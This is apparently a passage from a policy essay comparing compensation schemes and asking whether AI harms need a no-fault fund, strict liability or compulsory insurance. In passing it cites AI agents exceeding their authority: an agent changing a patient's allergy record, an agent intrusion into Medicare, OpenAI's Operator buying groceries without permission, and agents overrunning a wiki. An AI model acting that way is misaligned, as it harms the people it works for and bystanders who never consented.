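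The shortfall scheme added the £75,000 option in 2024. Eligible claims more than doubled in about nine months, to 9,437 in April 2025, and had reached 14,609 by July 2026. The Post Office had written to former postmasters to invite claims, and Williams thought that most of the new claimants had applied because of this. But he also found it hard to believe that thousands of people who had lost anything like £75,000 would have waited four years to claim, and he concluded that many of the new claimants were probably receiving a windfall.

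The payments to people who had settled earlier support the same conclusion. About 1,800 of the first 2,424 claimants to settle had accepted less than £75,000, and the Post Office spent some £120 million topping them up to that amount. That is roughly £67,000 each, so they had probably settled for less than £10,000 on average. Some had undervalued their claims, since few had seen a lawyer. Williams thought it likely that the top-ups had corrected some low settlements and overpaid other claimants, but he leaned towards the view that many now had more than they were owed.

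The fixed award did not obviously save public money either. Lawyers' fees for running the shortfall scheme came to £90.6 million, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). If all of that went on the roughly 5,000 claims outside the fixed route, the fees were about £18,000 a claim, and a £75,000 award would be cheaper than an assessment only for someone whose assessed loss was above about £57,000. This leaves out the Post Office's own staff and the claimants' lawyers. The government did get speed and an end to arguments with elderly people who had waited twenty years. Williams was certain that without fixed awards the government would still have been many years from paying everyone. But he feared that officials facing a growing bill for fixed awards would become meaner with the people who had lost the most.

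Claimants originally had to make a final choice between the fixed sum and an assessment. The Post Office argued that if the £75,000 stayed available, everyone would try for more and the backlog would return. Williams thought this argument had some merit but proposed a compromise, which the government adopted. Since 9 October 2025, claimants have been able to return to the fixed sum within three months of their first assessed offer, according to a minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th October 2025* (2025). The government also agreed to pay for legal advice and to allow appeals from people who had taken the fixed sum if they could show an arguable case that they had lost more (the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)*).

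*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that by late October 2026 taxpayer-funded compensation had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled. *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, in the Morning Star, reported that in June a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu, the software's supplier, to make an interim payment "immediately". As after the Prestige oil spill, victims did not have to wait for the supplier to pay, but whoever compensated them had trouble recovering any of the money.

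### Robodebt: refunds from the government's own files

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she was on benefits. The government would treat her yearly income of A$26,000 as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 for which she had truthfully reported zero. Unless she could explain the difference, it would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

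The law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by deducting it from their tax refunds and later benefits.

In 2020 the government began to pay this money back. The agency had calculated each debt and recorded each repayment, so it could work out what it owed without asking anybody for evidence. Most people only had to make sure the agency had their current bank details. This scheme came closer to paying automatically than any other in this section because the losses were payments people had made to the defendant.

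Refunds did not compensate people for the years without the money or for the distress. A court-approved settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, less than A$300 each if divided among everyone who had paid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, published its report in 2023. It uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and these supported a much more serious allegation, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two claimants bound by the 2021 settlement applied to appeal against it. The government agreed to a new settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026.

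Of that sum, A$475 million is for compensation, less A$35 million for the company that financed the appeal. People choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, much as the postmasters did, but the fixed payments are far smaller:

- People who paid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without any evidence, because the government's data shows that they paid.
- People who were billed but never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them some loss.
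- Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for other distress that followed from a financial loss or physical harm.
- People close to someone whose death the debt helped to cause can claim for their own psychiatric illness, but only through an assessment.

The administrator expects to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after Robodebt ended. If assessed claims exceed the money left, those payments will all be reduced by the same percentage, though the court expected claimants to receive close to 100%. Any surplus goes back to the government.

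This time people had to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 would get nothing, although Beach later let in those who registered by 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which is at most 29% of those with unlawful debts. One objector pointed out that the first settlement had paid people without requiring them to register, and that poor and vulnerable people were the least likely to realise the rules had changed. The government already had a list of people who had paid unlawful debts, and the A$1,750 payment needs no evidence from them, so it is hard to see why they had to register for it. One reason may have been to save money, since paying A$1,750 to each of the 381,000 people who had paid would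 have cost up to A$667 million, well over the A$475 million available.

The measures that included Robodebt were supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily puts the programme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch €30,000

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and could demand a whole year's money back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to choose applications for officials to check, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Many lost their savings or homes.

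In December 2020, after a damning parliamentary report, the Dutch government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. Ministers wanted to avoid spending years valuing each parent's losses. They aimed to pay parents before May 2021 if they had registered by mid-February. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Early estimates put the number of affected families at about 26,000. Almost 70,000 parents had registered by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials eventually accepted roughly 40,000 of them as victims. The budget grew from about €500 million in early 2020 to more than €7 billion a few years later. Many parents waited years for a final decision.

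The flat payment explains part of the growth. A parent who had repaid only €1,500 had a strong reason to register, because a short check could qualify them for €30,000. Nobody could tell in advance who qualified, so officials also had to examine roughly 30,000 applications that they later refused, and then deal with objections. The payment also did not settle the hardest cases. A mother who had lost her job and her house could take the €30,000, ask for a full review of every year of her benefits, and then go to a separate committee for any remaining losses. The state had promised the €30,000 as a minimum, so it still had to assess these further claims individually.

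The government also kept expanding the scheme. It cleared parents' debts to public bodies and many private creditors, and it added payments for their children and former partners. Each addition was easy to justify but needed its own rules, staff and appeals. When the authority missed its legal deadlines, parents could ask a court to set a new one, with penalty payments if the authority missed it again. This moved their cases ahead of those of people who had not gone to court.

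Like the Australian government, the tax authority did hold the records, but they were spread over several old systems and mostly left out what parents had suffered. A database might record that an office reclaimed €18,000 in 2014, but not that the mother lost her house as a result.

### Half a million books on a list

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that summer for $1.5 billion. It told the court that none of its commercially released language models were trained on the pirated files, so strictly speaking the payments are for piracy rather than training.

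The settlement relies on a list of 482,460 books. The two sides agreed that every listed book met the conditions, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights, according to the judge's earlier opinion in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, on Midpage. The administrator could then look for the owners using records from author groups, more than 170 publishers and the US Copyright Office. Notices reached owners of 99.5% of the books, and by 16 April 2026 people had filed claims for 91.3% of them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

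Everyone receives the same amount per book, which the owners usually divide between author and publisher. After lawyers' fees and other costs, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates the payment as

$1,377,538,692 ÷ 440,490 claimed books = $3,127 a book.

A late surge of claims would have lowered the payment per book without raising Anthropic's total cost. Anthropic does not get back the money for books that nobody claims, so it gains nothing if authors don't hear about the settlement.

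Getting on the list was the difficult part. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The pirate libraries held around seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), so the list covers about 7% of them, or rather more if many were duplicates.

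Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out that foreign authors and publishers could claim if their books were registered in the United States. Writer Beware is therefore wrong to describe foreign works as excluded, but the registration requirement did shut out most foreign authors in practice, because copyright in their own countries arises without registration. A writer in Milan who publishes only in Italian, for example, would have had no reason to register in the United States.

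There were two reasons to require registration. Under American law, an author who registered in time can ask for statutory damages, which the court sets without proof of loss, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. A foreign author who never registered can still sue in the United States, but only for her losses or the infringer's gains. If Anthropic took one copy of her novel, her loss might be the price of one copy. Registration also gave the court a standard document for every book, which made it practical to treat half a million books as one case.

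Eight Italian publishers were among those who objected that the list was too narrow. The court overruled them because people whose books are not on the list are outside the settlement and so had no standing to object. Those people keep whatever claims they have, but the writer in Milan would have to sue Anthropic in California, at her own expense, for perhaps €20. Anthropic copied two novels from the same pirate library on the same day, yet the owners of one share $3,127 and the owner of the other gets nothing, because only the first novel's copyright had been registered in Washington years earlier.

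Language was an obstacle even for foreigners on the list. A Mexican author, Esquivel, learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline. She told the court that she could not understand the English notice and that nobody had provided one in Spanish. She had also had a stroke. The judge let her and her nephew, who was her co-author, opt out late. In the same order, the judge refused a late opt-out to a Beverly Hills lawyer who had been sent three notices.

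### Records, proof and open-ended promises

| | Who held the key records | What a claimant had to show | Fixed payment | Who missed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Post Office | A shortfall due to Horizon, and the size of the loss if above the fixed sum | £75,000 or £600,000 | Claimants' relatives, at first, and users of an older system |
| Robodebt | Government | Nothing for refunds; registration and sometimes loss for the later money | A$1,750 or A$1,000 | People who did not register, or who got a warning letter but no averaged debt |
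| Dutch benefits | Tax authority | That officials had treated them wrongly, and any loss above the minimum | €30,000 | Parents who missed the deadline, and at first people wronged over other benefits |
| Anthropic | Anthropic and the US Copyright Office | Ownership of a listed book | About $3,127 a book | Owners without timely US registration |

Claims were easiest when the payer could search a database that recorded the harm itself, as with Robodebt's refunds and Anthropic's list. The more a loss depended on later events, such as a bankruptcy, an illness or a broken marriage, the less the database helped and the longer the claim took. A log may be all the proof needed when an AI agent wrongly transfers €900, but if the agent wrongly reports someone as a fraudster, the log records the report and not the harm that follows from it.

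The fixed payments had opposite effects on total cost, depending on their size and on who carried the risk of extra claims. The British and Dutch governments offered an unknown number of claimants a sum far above what many had lost, with no limit on the total, and costs rose as more people claimed. The Australian and American settlements had a ceiling, so extra claims would reduce each claimant's payment instead of raising the total. The UN's commission for the Gulf War had no ceiling, but its $2,500 payments were small enough that a mistaken one hardly mattered. A fund for AI harms could probably afford the same leniency with payments of that size. If it paid €30,000 per claimant, it would need either a list of victims before it announced the sum or a budget that could triple.

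Who missed out depended mostly on eligibility rules written before much was known about the victims. Postmasters who had used Capture, an accounting program older than Horizon, had no scheme until October 2025 and had received just £8.5 million by the following July (*Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026)). Australians who received a Robodebt letter get nothing, however frightening it was, if they then supplied their real income and the government based their debt on the corrected figures. In both countries, the people left out could lobby their own politicians, as the Capture users did successfully, but people excluded by another country's scheme usually have no vote there.

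All four cases were also easier than many AI harms will be, because the payer was known and could pay. The British state backed the Post Office financially, two other governments paid for their own mistakes, and Anthropic could raise $1.5 billion. Claimants needed little proof because the payers had records, and courts, inquiries or political pressure could reach the people who kept them. The owners of a wiki overrun by unidentified agents would have no identified defendant to provide records or compensation.

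## Should AI have a compensation fund, or stricter liability?

The owners of that wiki could claim from a fund even if nobody identified the agents, but stricter liability would not help them without a defendant. When the developer is known, liability gives the developer a stronger reason to control its agents. A fund could weaken that reason by spreading the cost of compensation across the industry.

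### Proposals for a fund

*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes guarantee schemes modelled on those that repay depositors when a bank fails. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that courts mostly hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, while some AI systems fail in ways nobody could. A scheme would pay when the failure or the harm was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too costly or complicated. AI companies would have to join and pay in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. Separate schemes for fields such as finance or health care would sit within existing agencies. Claimants who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

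The proposal does not set a minimum loss, a maximum award or a rate of contribution. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also thought large shocks were so unlikely in AI that the schemes would not need to collect extra money after an accident. That assumption is less plausible now than it was in 2021, because thousands of businesses may be using the same model on the same day.

They took the claims procedure from the law professor Tracy Pearl, who in 2018 proposed a narrower American fund for people hurt by self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers would both pay a tax on each car. The fund would fully compensate injuries and deaths but not property damage, and manufacturers that joined would have to share data and help improve designs. Such a tax would be harder to apply to an AI agent, which may exist for only ten minutes, than to a car, which is sold once and registered.

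A European fund could cover the systems that the EU's AI Act already defines as high-risk. It might pay for physical and psychological injuries from those systems, whether or not the system was defective, and leave claims for lost property and money to the courts. The company that put the system on the market would contribute, or its distributor would if the company was outside the EU. Using the Act's definitions would avoid many arguments about which systems are covered, but the Hamburg patient would probably get nothing. The agent that changed her allergy record was a general-purpose one doing an unrelated task, which does not obviously fit any of the Act's high-risk categories.

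*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares vaccine, nuclear and financial schemes as models for cross-border AI harm, but deliberately does not design an institution. Tran finds plenty of academic support for no-fault compensation but much less for having the state underwrite it. Private companies do most AI development for profit, so a public guarantee could make taxpayers cover the losses while the companies keep the gains.

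Tran makes an exception where the government helps to create the risk, for example in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Tran had already proposed a state-backed scheme for sandboxes in 2025. Public money is easier to defend there because the regulator allowed the test and learns from it, and because injured bystanders never agreed to take part. But such a scheme would cover only supervised trials, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, since OpenAI was running its own evaluation.

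Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests starting with pilot funds in narrow fields. One could repay people when a financial agent makes an unauthorised transaction above some minimum. In early 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter had logged the agent in to his grocery account, so a company could argue that he was partly to blame. In Virginia and four other American jurisdictions, a claimant who is even 1% at fault for an accident generally recovers nothing. A no-fault fund would avoid that argument, although a loss of $31.43 would presumably fall below its minimum.

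Haykel warns that nobody has enough data on losses from AI agents to set contributions or awards properly. A fund might run out of money or charge companies far more than it needs. A government programme for reporting incidents would help, but it would take years to produce useful figures on rare, serious accidents.

The other warning is that a voluntary fund can lose its safest members. Suppose four developers cause average losses of $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $9 million a year. If they share the cost equally, each pays $4 million. The two safest would do better on their own, so they leave. The remaining two then pay $6.5 million each, so the safer one leaves too, and the most dangerous company is left insuring itself. Compulsory membership would prevent this, but the safest company would pay $3 million a year towards other companies' accidents.

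### The case for liability first

Supporters of liability want to keep each company's costs tied to the harm it does. They argue that a company that expects to pay has a financial reason to look for dangers and build protections before release (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

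Existing American law may not do this for AI agents. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the developer or the deployer should answer for an agent's conduct. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be legally responsible. The same article describes two bills in Congress that would change this. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is still fault liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care.

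The strictest detailed proposal is a model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
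- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. It exempts deployers, universities and ordinary users. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers worked on the model, they are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole award from any of them. Suppose one developer trains a model, another modifies it, and the modified model causes $2 billion of damage. If the second developer has only $100 million, victims can collect everything from the first, which then has to pursue the second for its share.

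Developers that publish a model's weights, the files anyone needs to run a copy, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from those copies. Victims of such harm would have someone to sue even when nobody can trace the person who ran the copy.

Most victims' cases would never meet these thresholds. The Medicare intrusion did not come close, and the case of the ten-person firm whose agent cost 10,000 businesses $50 million would not either. The bill would leave the Hamburg patient's existing claims intact, but she could sue under it only if at least 499 other people had also been seriously injured, which she might have no way of knowing. The thresholds make sense for preventing catastrophes, but they make the bill a poor substitute for a fund. The computing threshold will also cover fewer systems over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the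 same performance from less training.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, would instead define the harm by type. It recommends strict liability for developers and some deployers when AI contributes to attacks on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that the attackers will often be small, hostile groups that could never pay their victims.

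Porcaro would rely on an existing American doctrine, strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. The company hosting a model and the customer using it could both be liable for the full harm, and a jury would not have to decide what counts as careful AI development. But courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, so a data breach or a fraud might not qualify. Porcaro thinks judges could extend the doctrine to such harms, or state legislatures could write a similar rule.

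In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) wants AI companies to be liable both for what their systems do and for the catastrophic risks they create. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* notes that he has compared frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, whose owners are strictly liable if the animals hurt someone.

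Strict liability can't deal with a disaster so large that no company could pay for it. Weil's 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes extra damages in smaller cases that could have ended much worse. Suppose an agent breaks into a power company and does $1 million of damage, but each break-in of that kind has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, so a court could add that amount to the award. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. The weakness of this approach is that somebody would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure, and the two sides' experts might differ by a factor of 100.

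### When does a company pay for safety?

The liability camp's main objection to a fund is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of an accident. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. A safety measure costing $3 million a year would cut the chance to 5%. On average it prevents

(0.10 − 0.05) × $100 million = $5 million

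of damage a year, so it is worth buying. But the developer saves only its own share of that $5 million. If it cares about nothing but money, it will buy the measure only if it expects to bear more than 60% of the damage.

| Arrangement | What the developer pays for an accident, on average | Yearly saving from the measure | Does it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | $5 million | Yes |
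| Ten companies share the cost equally | $10 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Fund recovers the full cost from the developer in 70% of cases, and ten companies share the rest | $73 million | $3.65 million | Yes |
| Full liability, but the developer has only $40 million | $40 million | $2 million | No |

The objection is right about a fund that shares costs equally and never pursues anyone. But recourse solves the problem if the fund recovers the money often enough, which in this example means in about 56% of cases. Haykel cites the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund as a precedent, because it can pay victims immediately and then pursue whoever caused the spill.

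But a 70% recovery rate would be very high by the standards of the international oil funds. After the Hebei Spirit spill, Samsung's liability limit was about 4% of what the 1992 Fund had paid the Korean government. An AI fund would need access to the developer's logs and a liability limit high enough to let it recover much of what it paid out. It would recover nothing from a developer it could not identify, but neither would a victim who sued.

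The last row of the table is a problem for the argument for stricter liability. A court cannot take more than $40 million from a company that has $40 million, so doubling the damages would make no difference. Any developer with less than $60 million would skip the measure. The same is true of much larger companies if the accident is big enough, which is why Weil wants to charge for the risk beforehand.

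These developers have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputations, regulators and the cost of their own downtime, so some would buy the measure anyway. The calculation also assumes they know the odds. A company that wrongly believes its risk is already 1% will not spend $3 million under any of these arrangements.

### Compulsory insurance

The law could require the $40 million company to insure for the full $100 million. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the company's premium would be $10 million a year without the safety measure and $5 million with it. The company would save $5 million by spending $3 million, as a rich company would under full liability, and victims could collect the whole $100 million.

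This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has the measure. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, the company saves nothing by being careful, whereas without insurance it would have saved $2 million. The insurer therefore needs the right to inspect tests and logs, and the expertise to understand them.

Weil's 2024 paper recommended compulsory insurance, and in November 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for governments to make AI companies buy insurance like that used for nuclear power. The market for AI insurance is still new. Tran reports that insurers at Lloyd's of London have started to cover losses from AI errors, but other insurers have become less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies.

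One reason for caution is that many customers depend on the same few models. An insurer with 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss every year, should expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all 1,000 customers use one model, and that model fails everywhere at once in one year out of 100, the insurer will still pay an average of $10 million a year, but it will owe $1 billion in the bad year. It would therefore need about 50 times as much in reserve.

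Insurers can therefore handle mistakes specific to one customer better than faults in a widely used model. For faults in a widely used model, someone else would have to provide additional money beyond the insurance, as governments and other reactor owners do for nuclear accidents. Tran adds that some countries have weak insurance markets, so an insurance requirement could shut out their companies.

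### Would strict liability slow useful development?

Erdélyi and Erdélyi support a fund partly because they think general strict liability would "strangle AI innovation". For cases where the harm was foreseeable, they would even soften the ordinary test for negligence. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is lower than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social value of AI, U, so that the company is careless only if

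P × L > B + U.

The safety measure above prevents an expected loss of $5 million and B is $3 million, so omitting it would be negligent. If a court put U at $4 million, the right side would rise to $7 million and the company could omit the measure without being negligent. That seems wrong, because society would normally keep the AI system's benefits with the measure in place. Only benefits lost because of the measure, such as a delayed medical product, should count against it.

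A better argument for caution is that developers receive only part of the value their products create. Ramakrishnan, who compares negligence with strict liability in the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses these "externalized benefits" in relation to liability for misuse. For example, a model might earn its developer $30 million a year and save users $100 million more than they pay for it, while criminals use it to cause $50 million of damage. Society would gain $80 million overall, but a developer liable for all the damage would lose $20 million and might withdraw the model.

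The developer could raise its prices instead, since users have $100 million to spare. The argument is therefore weakest for models sold to businesses, and strongest for free models and for research that mostly benefits people who never pay. For those, there is a decent case for letting a fund or the public cover part of the cost of misuse, provided the developer was careful.

In other industries, greater liability has been linked to both more and less patenting. In a 2017 study, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that there was less patenting of medical devices in American states that limited doctors' liability, apparently because doctors had less reason to buy safer technology. Their later study found that patenting of medical implants fell sharply when lawsuits in the United States raised the risk for companies supplying plastics for implants. The suppliers had earned little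 from implants and could stop selling to that market. An AI developer could likewise refuse to serve hospitals if they brought in little revenue and a lot of liability.

The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil (2025) defends the opposite position in *The Case for AI Liability*. One compromise, which Haykel credits to Weil, would shield developers from claims by customers who chose to use a certified product but not from claims by outsiders. This seems sensible because customers can negotiate over price and risk, whereas the Hamburg patient had no contract with anyone in Texas.

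### What happened to accident rates under no-fault schemes?

If moral hazard is serious, accidents should rise when a place replaces lawsuits with no-fault compensation. The best evidence on this comes from car accidents. From the early 1970s, some American states required injured drivers to claim from their own insurers and let them sue other drivers only over serious injuries. Haykel counts twelve states with no-fault motor insurance today.

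In a 1982 study, the economist Elisabeth Landes compared fatal accidents between 1971 and 1976 in states with and without these laws. Moderate limits on lawsuits were associated with 2% to 5% more fatal accidents, and the strictest limits with as many as 10% to 15% more. But when Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis in 1986 with several more years of data, the increase disappeared. David Loughran of RAND, a research institute, also found no significant effect in 2001.

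A 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia supported Landes. They used figures from all 50 states and Washington, DC, for 1970 to 1998, and tried to allow for the fact that states did not adopt no-fault laws at random. States with rising accident costs, for example, may have been keener on reform. Cohen and Dehejia concluded that no-fault laws had increased traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that deaths rose when more drivers had insurance, so the same moral hazard exists under ordinary liability.

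New Zealand made a bigger change in 1974, when it replaced the right to sue for compensation with a public scheme that still pays for accidental injuries of almost every kind. In a 1985 study, Craig Brown found no sign that road deaths rose after the change, but the government had lowered speed limits during the oil crisis at about the same time, which could have hidden an increase. In 1989, Ian McEwin compared New Zealand with the Australian states and territories. He estimated that road deaths were about 16% higher where no-fault schemes had replaced the right to sue, but found no such effect where people could claim no-fault benefits and still sue.

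In 1978 Quebec abolished lawsuits over road injuries, made insurance compulsory and charged drivers much the same premium for injury cover whatever their record. Marc Gaudry estimated that deaths rose by about 7%. He attributed the increase largely to the flat premiums and to newly insured drivers, rather than to the loss of the right to sue.

Together, these studies suggest that no-fault compensation can increase accidents, probably by less than 20%, and that the design of the scheme matters a great deal. They may understate the danger for AI, because a reckless driver can die in the crash, while an AI developer is rarely near the people its system injures. But companies calculate costs more carefully than drivers do, so they should respond more to a well-designed charge.

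### Charging each company for its own risk

A risk-rated levy is a charge of this kind. Suppose a fund needs $12 million from two developers with equal sales. A flat levy would take $6 million from each. If assessors judge one to be three times as risky as the other, a risk-rated levy would take $9 million from the riskier one and $3 million from the other. The safer developer would not have to subsidise its rival, and the riskier one could lower its levy by reducing its risk.

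American workers' compensation shows that a compensation scheme can encourage safety without lawsuits. Injured workers generally cannot sue their employers, but large employers pay premiums that depend on their own accident records. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that deaths at work would be a fifth to a third higher without the system. Small employers have too few accidents for their records to be a reliable measure of risk, so insurers charge them mainly according to their industry.

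For serious accidents, even the largest AI developer would be in the same position as the small employer. A company with a 10% yearly chance of a disaster has a 73% chance of avoiding one for three years, and a company that has cut its yearly risk to 5% has an 86% chance. Three years without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence of which company bought the safety measure. After ten years the figures would be 35% and 60%, but by then both companies would be using completely different models.

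The fund would have to judge the companies by other evidence, such as safety tests, independent audits and near misses. Its assessments would also need to be fairly accurate. In the earlier example, an accurate levy would fall by $5 million when the developer bought the safety measure. If the assessors credited the developer with only half the improvement, the levy would fall by $2.5 million and the developer would not buy the measure.

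Erdélyi and Erdélyi recommend borrowing methods from financial regulators, who have long experience of rating banks. Those regulators have had political trouble charging banks for risk, however. The United States introduced risk-based premiums for deposit insurance in 1993, but most banks paid nothing from 1996 to 2006, because the law largely stopped the insurer from charging well-rated banks once its fund reached a target size. As a result, the insurer collected very little from banks in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis.

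An AI levy that rose with each reported incident would also penalize developers for investigating their own systems, and they produce most of the evidence about their own near misses. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing old agent runs. Under such a levy, it would have paid more than a competitor that never checked its logs. To avoid this, the fund would have to charge more for missing or unreviewed logs than for an incident that a company found and reported itself.

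## Which features would work for which AI harms?

A fund that charges companies more for missing logs would also need those logs to decide claims. Earlier schemes mostly used records that somebody was already keeping. Ports measured oil, drivers displayed number plates, and banks could list the transfers that Egyptian workers had lost. AI companies keep records too, but victims usually cannot see them, and some companies delete them within weeks.

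| Feature | What made it work elsewhere | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Channelling | One easily named party that must carry insurance | Often, if a company hosts the model; rarely, if people run their own copies |
| Presumption of causation | Good evidence that the exposure can cause the injury | Yes for actions in a log, such as a wrong transfer; seldom for advice |
| Fixed awards | Similar losses, and sums too small to attract much fraud | Yes for small financial losses |
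| Sampling | Many similar claims, with papers that reviewers can check | Partly, because claimants can now fake papers with AI |
| Levy | An activity that somebody already measures | Yes for paid services; not for free copies or internal use |
| Layered cover | Insurers willing to sell the first layer | Not reliably |
| Local claims offices | A guarantee that someone abroad will repay them | Not yet, but governments could create one |
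| Guarantee fund | Proof that a vehicle was involved, and many insured drivers to share the cost | Mostly not |
| Recourse | A known wrongdoer with money and a high enough liability limit | Only for large, traceable companies |

### What would count as a covered incident?

Companies seldom compensate anyone for AI harm. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found compensation in only 65 recorded incidents, about 6%, typically at a company's discretion or after legal negotiation. The real share may be higher because private settlements rarely become public.

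A fund first has to define the incidents it covers. The OECD defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). That definition is useful for statistics but too broad for paying claims, because it might include an investor who lost money after a friend repeated a chatbot's share tip.

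A narrower definition could require all of the following:

- An AI agent took an action that no person had specifically approved.
- The action changed an account, a record, a device or data in another country.
- The loss is of a listed type, such as misdirected money, destroyed data or physical injury.
- Losses from the event total at least €1 million.

The Hamburg patient meets the first three conditions but would fail the last one because she is the only victim. The minimum should therefore apply only to financial losses. The definition would also have to cover injuries caused by someone relying on a record the agent had changed, since the clinic gave her the drug. The Medicare intrusion would qualify only if the clean-up had cost more than €1 million and the fund accepted claims from governments.

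The fund's director would decide once whether an event qualified. Each claimant would then have to show only that the event had affected them and how much they had lost.

### Whom should victims claim against?

A tanker's owner is usually easy to find and must have insurance. The nearest equivalent for AI is the deployer, which chooses the agent's task and could insure against its mistakes. But a deployer with ten employees may not survive a large loss. The developer is more likely to have money, though it may not know what the agent was doing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents, describes this split between deployers and developers. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool for building agents. It cannot foresee every use of those agents, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

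The company that hosts the model may be a better choice than either. The host is often the developer, but it can be a cloud provider that runs other companies' models. It has the customer's account and payment details and can suspend the agent. It could also refuse to open an account without proof of insurance, much as member states of the oil treaties must enforce insurance for tankers that use their ports. If the host paid victims, it could recover the money from a careless deployer. However, hosts might turn away small customers or charge them much more.

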